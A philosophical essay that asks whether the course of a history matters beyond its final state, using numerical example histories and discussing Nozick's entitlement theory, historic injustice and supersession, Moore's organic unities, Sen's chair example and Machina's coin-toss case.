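# Whether the Shape of a History Matters Beyond Where It Ends

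## Judging a history by its end, its total, its order or its causes

In moral philosophy, a history is a whole sequence of states and events. It can be the history of a person, a society or the human species. Two histories may end in the same condition after very different beginnings, and philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters in itself. Robert Nozick raised the question about property in the 1970s, and David Velleman raised it about the value of a life in 1991. The question is newer for humanity as a whole. People have argued since antiquity about whether the human condition is getting better or worse and what drives the change, but the philosopher Michal Masny, in *The Shape of History*, finds that hardly anyone has asked whether improvement would be better than decline if everything else were equal.

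Suppose two histories of a planet much like Earth end in the same flourishing world, with the same institutions and the same healthy, free people. In the first, separate nations chose to join together after long negotiation. In the second, one nation conquered the rest, and some centuries later the descendants of both sides live contentedly under the institutions the conquerors imposed. Most people would call the first history better, and the obvious reason is that wars kill and maim.

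That is a good reason, but it doesn't settle much, because a small change to the story removes it. Suppose that in the peaceful history an epidemic kills as many people as the war did, at the same dates and with as much pain. The two histories now have equal harm and the same ending. Someone who still prefers the peaceful history might think that the conquest was a wrong which taints what came after it, or that the final peace was an achievement in one history and only an aftermath in the other. Someone who no longer has a preference might care only about the ending, or might care about all the suffering along the way, which is now equal. Conquest mixes harm, timing, causes and injustice, so bare numbers are better than this example for showing which of them explains a preference.

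### Four histories in numbers

Suppose a history lasts for four equally long periods, with the same number of people alive in each, and then stops. Each period has a score for how well things go during it. The score can cover more than happiness, since Masny's comparisons also count equality, knowledge, works of art and biodiversity, among other things. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit warns that such figures suggest a precision that is impossible even in principle. He needs to assume only that a unit is roughly the same benefit anywhere on the scale, so that going from 2 to 4 is as large a gain as going from 6 to 8. The same assumption is enough for these four histories.

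| History | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total | Total with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 60 |
| Fall | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| High | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 80 |
| Lucky Rise | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 60 |

In Rise, each generation drains marshes and founds schools, and the next one lives better because of it. In Lucky Rise, the early generations work just as hard, but their projects fail. Life improves by the same amounts as in Rise because the climate turns mild and somebody happens to find rich deposits of ore.

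On the endpoint-only view, two histories with the same final state are equally good. Rise, High and Lucky Rise therefore tie at 8, and Fall comes last with 2. The first three periods of High contain 24 points of good against 12 in Rise, but this difference doesn't affect the ranking. A history that ran −50, −50, −50, 8 would also tie at 8. The view faces a further problem if every species eventually dies out, because every history then has the same final state, an empty planet, and on a strict reading they all tie. To avoid this, a defender of the view has to pick some earlier moment as the one that counts and explain why.

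Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) presents something close to this picture, in which generation after generation labours on a building that only the latest will inhabit. Kant was describing a purpose in nature, not adding up value, and he thought the arrangement necessary for a species whose abilities mature only over many lifetimes, but he still called it strange. The endpoint-only view leaves out roughly what makes it strange, which is that the earlier generations had lives too.

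On the additive view, those lives count too. A history is worth the sum of the value of its moments, in whatever order they come, so High is best with 32 and the other three tie at 20. People resist the tie between Rise and Fall. Masny reports that many have a strong intuition in favour of improvement, so strong that they think a god choosing which of two such worlds to set in motion ought to choose the improving one. He finds the intuition puzzling because the two histories contain the same periods in a different order. If we imagine that the same people live in both, each exactly as well off but at different dates, it is hard to say for whom Fall is worse.

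Anyone who still ranks Rise above Fall has to let order count. One way is the temporal location account, on which goods count for more when they come later. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four periods, Rise scores 60 and Fall 40. Another is the pattern account, on which an upward order of good and bad periods is itself good, in addition to what the periods contain. A crude version adds a point to the total for every point gained from one period to the next and subtracts one for every point lost. Rise then scores 26 and Fall 14, while High, which never changes, stays at 32.

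If that bonus is three points for every point gained, Rise scores 38 and beats High, although no period of Rise is better than the matching period of High and three are worse. Anyone who thinks patterns matter must either keep the bonus small or accept that it can be better for early generations to be poor so that there is something to improve on. Giving later periods extra weight never has this consequence, because as long as all the weights are positive, a history that is at least as good in every period and better in some always ranks higher.

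Giving the ending extra weight is also very different from counting only the ending. In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Fletcher argues that a person's well-being at the end of life contributes more to the value of the whole life than well-being at any other point. If we apply this to the four histories by counting the last period double, High scores 40 and Rise scores 28, whereas they tie on the endpoint-only view.

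Rise and Lucky Rise have the same scores at the same dates, so neither this arithmetic nor any other rule that uses only scores and dates can separate them. To prefer Rise, one has to hold a relational view, on which the value of a history depends partly on how its events relate to one another. The best-known relational view is the narrative account, on which it matters, for example, whether effort is rewarded or someone learns from a mistake. Lucky Rise is modelled on a case in Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991), in which a politician toils for years until he either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. He may be equally well off afterwards in both versions, but his toil leads to his success only in the first.

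A relational view doesn't favour every history that improves. On the narrative account, Lucky Rise may be no better than a version of Fall in which the weather simply got worse. That ranking depends on facts that the numbers leave out.

The example depends on whether the scores already include the value of being earned, a problem that Brown's *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* sets out for individual lives. The philosopher Dale Dorsey imagines somebody who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, American college football's best-known award. Dorsey thinks the moment of winning is worth less to that person than to a player who trained for years. If he's right, the 8 at the end of Lucky Rise should be lower, say 6. Rise is then better by 20 to 18 on the additive view, and no rival theory is needed. If the scores do include such value and the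 totals are still equal, an additive theorist has to say that the two histories are equally good, which doesn't explain the intuition that prompted the discussion.

So the example must stipulate that each score measures how good a period is apart from its connections to the others. Dorsey would rather let the connections change the scores and then add them up as usual. Brown objects that connections run in both directions. If success in period 4 redeems the hardship of period 1, then the people of period 1 were faring better than anyone could have known, and how well they fared is not settled until the history is over. That is a serious drawback of keeping the sum, and it seems more natural to count the connections directly towards the value of the whole.

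Historical principles, as Nozick (1974) uses the term in *Distributive Justice*, are principles on which the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. They differ from relational views of value, which also look at causes, though the two are easy to confuse. Nozick includes gambling winnings and found objects among the ordinary sources of people's holdings, so the holdings in Lucky Rise could all be just. Anyone who thinks Lucky Rise is a worse history than Rise must therefore object to something other than injustice. And if slaves had drained the marshes in Rise, that history would be deeply unjust even though the effort succeeded.

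Nozick's opposing term, "end-state principle", covers more than the endpoint-only view, despite its name. He first applies it to principles based on who has what at a single moment, then extends it to principles that cover a series of such moments, including the utilitarian principle of adding up well-being over time. The additive ranking of High above Rise and the endpoint-only tie between them are both end-state judgments in his sense, because neither depends on where anyone's share came from.

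### What "only the outcome matters" can mean

Critics often say utilitarians think that only the outcome matters. Utilitarians ordinarily take "outcome" to mean everything that happens, including in early periods, which makes the slogan compatible with the additive view. It would express the endpoint-only view if "outcome" meant the final state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classic doctrine of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick is that an act is right if and only if the total good for all minus the total bad for all is greater than for any alternative act. This formula gives no date special weight. The philosopher Toby Ord's framework for comparing humanity's possible trajectories works in the same way, but uses the area under a curve instead of a sum.

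The two readings can imply opposite choices. If the last period of Rise were 14 instead of 8, Rise would end far better than High. On the endpoint-only view, it would then be the better history. On the additive view, it would still be worse, with 26 points against High's 32, and its last period would have to exceed 20 for Rise to be better.

Utilitarians give full weight to the suffering of everyone harmed on the way to a good society, so it is unfair to accuse them of forgetting these people. They may still judge that a long and happy enough future outweighs that suffering, and objecting to this judgment is a different and perhaps more serious charge. A utilitarian who compares the conquest with the equally deadly epidemic will also find no reason in the total to prefer one to the other.

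### Worth in itself and usefulness

Much of the appeal of a slow, cooperative path may lie in what it leads to. A slow path leaves time to notice errors, and institutions that people have built for themselves may last longer than ones that a conqueror forced on them. These are good reasons to go slowly, but they show only that the path has instrumental value, so someone who holds the endpoint-only view can accept them all. For example, the slow path might have a 90 per cent chance of a final state worth 8 and the fast path a 60 per cent chance, with failure on either path leading to a final state worth nothing. The expected values of the endpoints are then 7.2 and 4.8, so the slow path is better even if only the endpoint matters.

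To test whether something has intrinsic value, or value for its own sake, philosophers imagine it without its effects and ask whether we would still prefer it. Parfit does this for equality. He imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, so inequality between them can't cause envy or domination. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. Anyone who prefers the second outcome because the first is unequal, despite the second's slightly lower average, must think inequality is bad in itself.

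The four histories need the same treatment, so they stop after period 4. Otherwise, a reader comparing Rise with Fall is likely to look ahead to a fifth period and guess 10 for Rise and 0 for Fall. A preference based on that guess is a preference for a larger total. The scores must also include any pride in progress and dread of decline, so that the additive view can count them.

The toil in Rise also can't owe its special value simply to having been useful. Velleman points out that if a means added value of its own to the end it serves, people would have reason to reach their ends by the most roundabout route available. So earned success must be better than a windfall for some reason other than the extra steps.

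### Good and just

A history can be bad without being unjust. Parfit's example is inequality in natural talent and health. Some egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are born worse off than others, even when nobody could have prevented it. Others object to inequality only when it is unjust, and hold that injustice requires wrongdoing. Their objection is strictly to how a state of affairs came about, so they don't object to inequality that arose without wrongdoing.

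The victims of the epidemic and the conquest suffered equally, but only the victims of the conquest were wronged. One could conclude that the two histories are equally good even though one contains an injustice, much as two people can be equally rich when one of them is a thief. The final worlds would then look identical, but in one of them some families would live on land to which others had a better claim. Or one could hold that the injustice makes the history itself worse, beyond the pain it caused. Parfit leaves room for this view when he describes injustice, as the second kind of egalitarian understands it, as a special kind of badness. Someone who holds only the first view has a reason to give the land back, but no reason yet to wish, for the sake of a better world, that the epidemic had struck instead of the army.

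## Nozick on justice and how a distribution came about

In the conquerors' world, someone may have a better claim to the land than the families now living on it, depending on who held it earlier and how it changed hands. The best-known theory that makes justice depend on such facts is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). Nozick defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. In Chapter 7, he replies to people who think the state must do more to achieve distributive justice.

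Nozick dislikes even the word "distribution", because it suggests that somebody handed out the shares and might have done so carelessly. In a free society nobody hands out shares. People get things from each other through exchange or as gifts, so he prefers the word "holdings".

### Four kinds of principle

On a current time-slice principle, such as equality of present incomes, the justice of a distribution depends only on who has what at one moment. If Ann has ten and Ben has five, swapping their shares makes no difference to how just the distribution is, because the profile of shares stays the same. Nozick thinks few people accept such a principle. Nobody would assess the small share of a convicted murderer without asking what he did. A socialist who thinks workers are entitled to what they produce would object to a society where the owners of capital had the workers' portion and the workers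 had the owners', even if the profile of shares were exactly right.

End-state principles include these and principles that cover a longer period. Schmidtz (2006), in *Nozick*, illustrates the difference with two families who have the same jobs at the same factory. The Joneses are three years older and started three years earlier, so they get each seniority raise three years before the Smiths do. The families' incomes are unequal now but may be equal over a lifetime. Two workers whose incomes followed Rise and Fall respectively would be an extreme case, because their pay would be unequal in all four periods but each would earn a total of 20.

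A patterned principle makes shares vary with some natural dimension, such as need, effort or moral merit. Such a principle may or may not be historical. Applying "to each according to I.Q." requires people's test scores as well as their incomes, but no information about what they have done. "To each according to moral merit" is both patterned and historical, because applying it requires looking at people's past conduct.

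| Principle | What one needs to know | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has the same income now | Present incomes | Current time-slice |
| Everyone has the same lifetime income | Incomes at every date | End-state, but not time-slice |
| A higher I.Q. brings a higher income | Incomes and I.Q. scores | Patterned, but not historical |
| Greater moral merit brings a larger share | Shares and past conduct | Patterned and historical |
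| People hold what they justly acquired | Where each holding came from | Historical, but not patterned |

Nozick's usage does not quite fit the table, because he also uses "pattern" for the overall designs that end-state principles produce. But Schmidtz is right that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles, and this limits what Nozick has shown. The murderer's case is an excellent objection to time-slice principles. It does not count against distribution by desert, because people who believe in desert also take the murder into account, so Nozick needs a separate argument against desert.

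The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a sharper example against end-state principles. Three people could have incomes of 12, 10 and 9, or of 4, 22 and 13, or of 20, 8 and 8. Anyone who wants the largest total will choose 4, 22 and 13. Anyone who wants the most equal incomes, or wants the lowest income to be as high as possible, will choose 12, 10 and 9. But suppose the person with 4 is the slave of the person with 22, and the person with 13 is the overseer. With 12, 10 and 9, the same person is free except for one week of forced work a month, and he is entirely free only with 20, 8 and 8. It would be absurd to choose among these distributions without knowing who is free.

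A utilitarian can answer that incomes are a bad measure, and that the slave's misery would lower the total if the figures measured well-being. This accounts for the misery but not for the wrong of owning somebody. However, the slavery in the example is going on while the three people earn their incomes, so the example shows that a table of incomes leaves out something important, but not that the missing fact must lie in the past.

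### The entitlement theory

Nozick's own view has three parts:

- **Acquisition:** how someone can come to own a thing that nobody owned before.
- **Transfer:** how a holding can pass from one person to another, which includes gifts and voluntary exchange and excludes theft and fraud.
- **Rectification:** what people must do when someone has violated the rules of acquisition or transfer.

If nobody had ever broken the rules, people would be entitled to exactly those holdings that they acquired justly or received by just transfer from someone entitled to them. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold under it.

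Nozick sums this up in the sentence "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just", and he compares the steps to rules of logic, which lead from true premises only to true conclusions. He also notes a limit to the comparison. A conclusion that could be deduced from true premises is true even if nobody deduces it, but a thief isn't entitled to keep stolen goods just because his victims could have given them to him. So two worlds can have the same people and the same holdings, and those holdings could have come about justly in both, yet one world can be unjust because its holdings actually came about unjustly.

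Nozick leaves the content of all three principles largely open. On acquisition, he starts from John Locke's idea that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, then questions it. He asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. He keeps one condition from Locke, the Lockean proviso. Under it, taking something out of common use doesn't create a permanent property right if it leaves other people worse off than they would have been had it stayed free for all to use, unless the owner compensates them.

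The proviso also limits what owners may do later. According to *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The owner of one of many water holes may not do so either if all the others dry up. Nozick denies that this makes the proviso an end-state principle. A researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it on any terms, however desperately the sick need it, because the researcher has taken nothing from them that they would otherwise have had. The cases do differ in this way, but even on Nozick's theory, fair acquisition doesn't fully determine an owner's rights. The owner of the last water hole acquired it fairly and has done nothing wrong since, yet his rights shrink because the other holes dried up.

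### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Nozick begins his argument against patterns by supposing that a society has achieved whichever distribution the reader thinks is just, perhaps equal shares for all. He calls this distribution D1. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to his team's home games. Spectators gladly drop the money into a separate box with his name on it. Over the season a million people come, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2 and asks what could be unjust about it.

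The argument has five premises:

1. D1 is just.
2. People's shares under D1 are theirs to give away or exchange.
3. The spectators pay voluntarily.
4. The payments leave everybody else's share as it was.
5. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

If all five are true, D2 is just even though it no longer fits the pattern that was supposed to make D1 just. Nozick also concludes that a government can keep a pattern in place only by continually interfering in people's lives, either by stopping them from making such payments or by repeatedly taking the money back.

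Opponents can hardly deny that D1 is just, since they chose it, but they can object to how Nozick describes what they chose. The philosopher John Rawls, the main target of Nozick's chapter, applied his principles to the basic rules of a society and the incomes people can expect over a lifetime under those rules, not to the money they hold at a given moment. If one of the rules is a 70 per cent tax on very high earnings, Chamberlain pays $175,000, keeps $75,000 and knew this when he signed. The tax then takes nothing to which he was entitled under D1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Eric Mack, replies that tastes, skills and technology change unpredictably, so a government that wants to keep the worst-off as well off as possible must keep changing the rules, and each change will upset somebody's legitimate plans. This is a fair objection to frequent changes,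 but it is much less convincing against a tax rate that parliament revises every few years after a public debate.

Nozick's argument depends more than it seems to on the premise that people may do what they like with their shares. Chamberlain can keep all the money only if the spectators had full property rights in their quarters, including the right to pass them on free of tax, and critics complain that Nozick simply assumes they did. Pomona College's *Nozick on Justice*, a set of lecture notes, argues that the dispute depends on which rights people have. If children have a right to equal educational opportunities, a tax that pays for their schools doesn't violate anybody's rights. The notes add that most patterns would let Chamberlain earn more than other people, and that only a very strict egalitarianism would forbid it.

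Nozick's defenders answer that he doesn't need to assume any particular rights, because the problem is internal to patterned theories. They say that supporters of these theories distribute shares in the name of justice, then take back the results for the same reason when people use their shares. Nozick asks what a share is for if people can't do something with it. But a spectator who pays a quarter to watch a basketball game has done something with it, even if the quarter is taxed. The objection would be a problem for an egalitarian who promised people unlimited control over their shares, but few egalitarians have promised that.

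Nozick has a separate argument that taxing wages is wrong. He thinks that taking the earnings of five hours' work is like making someone work five hours for other people's purposes, and that it gives those people a kind of part-ownership of the worker. This argument depends on a view about who owns a person's labour, and Chamberlain's contract does not establish that view.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist critic of Nozick, pointed out that someone can be willing to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play without being willing for Chamberlain to have it, so the spectators may not have consented to D2. The box with Chamberlain's name on it shows them where each coin goes. But no spectator chooses whether Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, because staying at home would reduce the sum by only 25 cents. A fan who would much rather live among equals could therefore still buy a ticket every week.

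Cohen also attacked the premise about third parties. People who never went to a game have as much money as before, but what they can do with it depends partly on what others have. Chamberlain can now outbid them for a house or buy the local newspaper. Their children, who agreed to none of this, will grow up in a society where one family has far more power than the rest. In a footnote in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick grants that a transfer may change a third party's options, but asks what we would say if the two parties had independently used their holdings to the same effect. He is right that we don't normally get a veto over how others spend their money just because it affects us. But Chamberlain can use the money in ways that a million people with a quarter each could not easily coordinate. Nozick's dismissal of envy as a ground for complaint doesn't answer this objection about power.

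Cohen's counterexample to the remaining premise, about just steps, is a rolling pin that rolls out of one person's kitchen and down the hill into a neighbour's, where the neighbour innocently takes it for one he lost long ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the pin still belongs to its first owner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the example does not apply to Nozick's view, because for him a just step must actually transfer a title, not merely be free of injustice. This seems correct, although it also shows how much Nozick leaves to his readers' intuitions about which steps transfer a title.

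Nozick's own example of the water holes is a more serious problem for this premise. He says that if one person may not appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, he may not buy it all from its owners either, even if each sale would be unobjectionable on its own. So he accepts that a series of fair bargains can have an unacceptable result. He can make this consistent by adding the proviso to the rules of transfer, but then an egalitarian can ask for a stricter limit that protects people from domination as well as thirst. Nozick sets his baseline so low that he expects a free market never to breach it, but nothing in the Chamberlain story justifies setting it there.

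The argument succeeds against anyone who wants an exact pattern at every moment. They would have to object to gifts as well as to paying to watch basketball, and Nozick remarks that families are a problem for patterned theories because parents keep giving things to their children. He admits that some very weak patterns might survive free exchange, but he only conjectures which ones.

### When the past was unjust

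The account so far assumes that people acquired and transferred their holdings justly, but hardly any real holding has a history free of force or fraud. Under the principle of rectification, one uses what is known about past injustices to estimate what people would have held without them, then brings holdings into line with that estimate. Where several things might have happened, Nozick suggests using the expected value. If someone stole a herd of ten goats that would otherwise have been equally likely to grow to thirty or to die of disease, the estimate is fifteen.

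This calculation is manageable for a theft last year, but nobody can carry it out for wrongs done two centuries ago. Nozick asks whether the descendants of those who benefited owe anything, and how far back one must go, but he doesn't answer. He does suggest that if victims of injustice generally end up worse off, and the poorest people are the most likely to descend from victims, a rough rule might be to organise society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible. This is close to a principle of Rawls's that Nozick spends much of the chapter attacking. He says the example may well be implausible and that it would go too far "to introduce socialism as the punishment for our sins". Yet he allows a very large exception to a theory best known for its use against redistribution. He concedes that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state for a while, and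 that his theory can't be used to condemn a particular welfare scheme unless it is clear that rectification could not justify it.

The legal and political philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different difficulty in 1992. His supersession thesis holds that a claim arising from a past injustice can lapse because circumstances have changed. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, illustrates the reasoning with a group that wrongfully takes land belonging to another. At first, the dispossessed group has a claim to get the land back. Many generations later, the takers' descendants have built their lives there and depend on the land for survival. Expelling them now would be a serious wrong, so their present claim to the land supersedes the old one. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, notes that Waldron focused on the Maori land that settlers wrongfully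 appropriated in New Zealand.

Waldron doesn't deny that the taking was unjust, or that history matters to ownership. His thesis resembles Nozick's own treatment of the last water hole, where a change in circumstances alters what an owner may do. If changing circumstances can weaken a good title, it is hard to see why they could never strengthen a bad one. This raises the worry that thieves can gain a right simply by holding on long enough. But someone can accept the thesis and still deny that it applies to a particular case. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron establishes only that unjustly produced distributions may become just in certain limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear whether the colonisation of Australia meets those conditions.

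Harrison distinguishes restitution, which means giving back the very thing taken, from reparation, which can consist of payments, apologies or restored institutions. Someone who steals a bicycle and wrecks it can't return it but still owes its owner something. Similarly, the claim to have the land returned may lapse while the claim to be paid for it survives. Waldron has since limited his thesis to restitution.

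Lambrecht accepts this distinction but thinks Harrison gives the wrong basis for it. Harrison holds that people have a claim to redress only if the wrong made them worse off. For injustices generations ago, this raises what Parfit called the nonidentity problem. Events as large as the Atlantic slave trade changed who met whom and when they had children, so nobody alive today would have existed without them. If the lives of people today are worth living, it is hard to say that these events made them worse off. Even without this problem, so much has happened since that some other policy might have caused the same disadvantage anyway.

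Lambrecht's alternative is that a claim to redress arises from being wronged, whether or not any injury follows. A man who secretly sleeps in a stranger's bed while the owner is away wrongs the owner, even if he leaves no trace. If past acts also wronged people who are alive now, those people have a claim, and changed circumstances affect only the form of redress. This avoids both problems, but it requires showing how an act can wrong somebody born a century later. Lambrecht sketches two answers without committing to either. Rahul Kumar argues that slavery wronged Black Americans as a type, by marking all of them as inferior, even those not yet born. Douglas Sanderson argues that colonial governments violated Indigenous peoples' right to develop their own political institutions, and that these institutions remain subordinate today. Sanderson's answer is easier to accept, but partly because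 the wrong he describes is still going on. Kumar's is the one that bases present claims on acts committed generations ago, and it depends on the disputable idea that one can wrong individuals by wronging their type.

It could follow that the families on the conquered land may stay but still owe something to the descendants of the people their ancestors drove out. Their world would then differ in justice from the one the epidemic struck, even if nobody had to move.

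### A just history and a good one

It is less clear that origins matter in this way for institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gang that gains control of a powerful armed force through many years of murder and plunder, then has a sudden change of heart and uses the force only to protect people's rights. Nozick seems committed to calling the resulting state illegitimate because of how it arose, but most of us would judge it mainly by how it behaves now. Someone who agrees with this can still think that stolen land should be returned where possible, since it had an owner before the theft.

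Even where the past determines what is just, it doesn't follow that a just history is better than an unjust one. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick imagines two unconnected planets, one with fewer opportunities than the other. He says it would be better, but not fairer, if the poorer planet had more. The remark is about opportunities, but it shows that he treats goodness and justice as separate questions, and chapter 7 is about justice. He regards rights as limits on what people may do, not as goods to maximise, so he doesn't need to rank whole histories by value.

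Nozick mentions that love, like justice, depends on the past. Someone who loves a person doesn't transfer that love to a stranger with the same qualities, or even better ones. Their shared history gives the loved person a special importance, though it doesn't give anyone a right to anything. Nozick calls this puzzling but doesn't pursue it.

Whether life is getting better or worse also makes no difference to justice on Nozick's theory. Suppose that Fall came about without any theft. Owners sold their forests to people who felled them, parents stopped paying for schools, and donors lost interest in the hospitals. Life got steadily worse, from 8 to 2, although nobody sank below the level that the proviso protects. The holdings in period 4 are then exactly as just as those in period 1, and the people of period 4 have no claim against their grandparents for the money that would have kept the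 schools open. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, Nozick would see nothing illegitimate in consensual choices that broke radically with a culture's customs and traditions, and the same reasoning might extend to a humanity that willingly made way for other beings.

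## Whether consequentialism can count the past

Unlike Nozick, a consequentialist needs to rank whole histories. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how its outcome ranks against the outcomes of the alternatives. This seems to make the past irrelevant, because no choice can change it. If the families on the conquered land would flourish there exactly as much as the heirs of its former owners would, a consequentialist seems to have no reason to ask how the families got there.

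That conclusion depends on what counts as an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, utilitarians tend to assess an act only by what it causes, because they think only pleasure and pain matter. But it is now standard to include everything that would be true if somebody performed the act, such as whether it keeps a promise or compensates the victim of a past injustice. On this broad reading, giving land back to its owners' heirs and giving equally good land to strangers can have different outcomes, even if both produce equal happiness.

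### Wholes and their parts

A consequentialist who counts the past also needs a theory of value on which the past makes a difference. G. E. Moore offered one in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argues that we can't assume a whole's value equals the sum of its parts' values, and he calls a whole "organic" when the two differ. His example is consciousness of a beautiful object. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value or none. Consciousness alone may not be worth much either, since people are also conscious of dull things. Yet Moore thinks being conscious of something beautiful is very good.

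He insists that a part keeps the same value whether or not it belongs to a valuable whole. The last period of Rise and the last period of Lucky Rise can therefore both be worth 8, while Rise as a whole is worth more than 20. This avoids Brown's objection to Dorsey, because on this view success in period 4 doesn't change how well the people of period 1 were faring. The early toil in Rise is also part of the valuable whole, not just a means to later comforts. Under different laws of nature, the same comforts might have arrived without the toil, but earned prosperity can't exist unless somebody earned it.

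Moore saw no conflict between organic unities and judging acts by their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) classes him as an "ideal" consequentialist. He could therefore have appealed to organic unities to prefer Rise to Lucky Rise, long before anyone devised such cases.

*Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) summarises Moore's treatment of punishment, which involves the past directly. Suppose that someone's past wickedness is worth −10 and the suffering of a punishment would be worth −4. On the additive view, the total is −14, so the punishment only makes things worse. Moore thinks the two evils may combine into a whole that is less bad than the unpunished wickedness, say −8. The wickedness has happened whether or not anyone punishes it, so the −10 alone is no reason to prefer either option. The past affects the choice only because of how the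 punishment relates to it. Many people will doubt that suffering ever improves anything, but they can accept the same structure in a gentler case, such as returning stolen land.

Heathwood notes that critics resist by attributing the appeal of improvement and variety to their usefulness, but the scores of the four histories already include such effects. Another reply concerns pleasure in someone else's suffering. If pleasure is always good, adding up the value of the parts seems to imply that enjoying a stranger's pain makes things better. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman answers that merely being pleased is too unspecific to have any value. Only being pleased about some particular fact has value, so there is no good part to add.

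One could similarly say that prosperity has no value until we specify whether people earned it. But we might have to specify the entire history to do that. Then only the whole history would have a value and there would be no separate values to add up, so this defence would preserve the additive view in name only.

*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle and discusses his method of isolation, in which one judges a thing's value by imagining it existing alone. The method is hard to apply to histories, because few people have a clear intuition about the value of a fourth period that exists by itself. Moore's principle shows that a consequentialist can consistently value relations between periods, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular relation has value.

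### The chair at the party

The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar position in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), where he argues that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. He imagines a guest at a garden party who sees one chair that is more comfortable than the rest. The guest would be delighted if a bossy host ordered him to sit in it, but if he has to choose for himself, he takes a plainer one.

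The guest prefers the comfortable chair when the host chooses for him and the plain chair when he chooses for himself. These preferences seem contradictory if we consider only who ends up in which chair, which Sen calls the culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led there, so the guest can consistently rank being put in the comfortable chair first, taking the plain chair second and grabbing the comfortable chair last.

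The guest may only fear looking greedy. If so, he cares about a further effect of his choice, and the example doesn't show that process matters in itself. It could show that only if he would feel the same way with nobody watching.

The endpoint-only view ranks whole histories by their culmination outcomes. The additive view also omits who did what to whom, except where this affects the scores. The conquest and the equally deadly epidemic have the same culmination outcome and the same total, but very different comprehensive outcomes.

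### The mother's coin

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that she should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat outright. She replies that he has had his chance.

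Most parents would agree with her, but even her first preference violates standard decision theory. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If giving the treat to either child is worth 10, the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, so she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a child outright. This reasoning relies on a form of separability. Suppose one plan gives Abigail the treat however the coin lands, and another differs only in giving it to Benjamin on tails. Since both plans have the same result on heads, separability implies that this result can't affect which plan is better. The mother thinks it does, because Abigail would have got the treat on heads, and that makes it fair to give it to Benjamin on tails.

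Benjamin's demand for a second toss requires another principle, one of rational choice rather than morality, which the economist Peter Hammond calls consequentialism. On this principle, what someone should choose at any point depends only on the consequences that are still possible. Before the toss, the mother could give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or let a coin decide. She has the same three options after the toss, so if tossing was best before, it is still best. But if Benjamin wins the second toss, Abigail can demand another for the same reason. If the mother would pay a penny for a fair toss, she will keep paying and nobody will ever get the treat.

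Losses of this kind are the best argument on Hammond's side. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents the general argument that people with non-separable preferences end up badly off by their own standards in some series of choices, and then rejects it. If people value some gambles for their own sake, and not just for what they might lead to, then choices that look self-defeating may serve their ends. Machina's mother doesn't lose the pennies, because she stops after one toss. She would lose them only if she followed Hammond's principle as well as her taste for fairness.

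Machina also thinks that appealing to this principle begs the question. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (Gul and Lantto 1990) reports that he regards it as essentially the separability that his side rejects, extended over time. Gul and Lantto find his argument compelling. It is hard to see why someone who thinks heads is relevant to tails before the toss should accept that it becomes irrelevant once the coin has landed.

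Hammond is right that a past cost is not in itself a reason to do anything. Someone who has bought a theatre ticket and falls ill on the day gets no money back by going. But Machina is right that earlier events can change what a present act amounts to. Giving Benjamin the treat would have been an ordinary gift before the toss, but it would cheat Abigail afterwards.

Both points can be true if the outcomes include this difference. Suppose that giving the treat outright is worth 10, giving it to the winner of a fair toss is worth 12, and giving it to anyone after overturning a fair toss is worth 7. The mother then tosses the coin, because 12 is more than 10. Once Abigail has won, the mother gives her the treat, because tossing again would be worth only 7. She does the same in the original story, but here she is maximising expected utility and considering only the outcomes still open to her.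 Hammond could accept this, because he thinks anything that ought to affect a decision belongs among its consequences, even a sunk cost.

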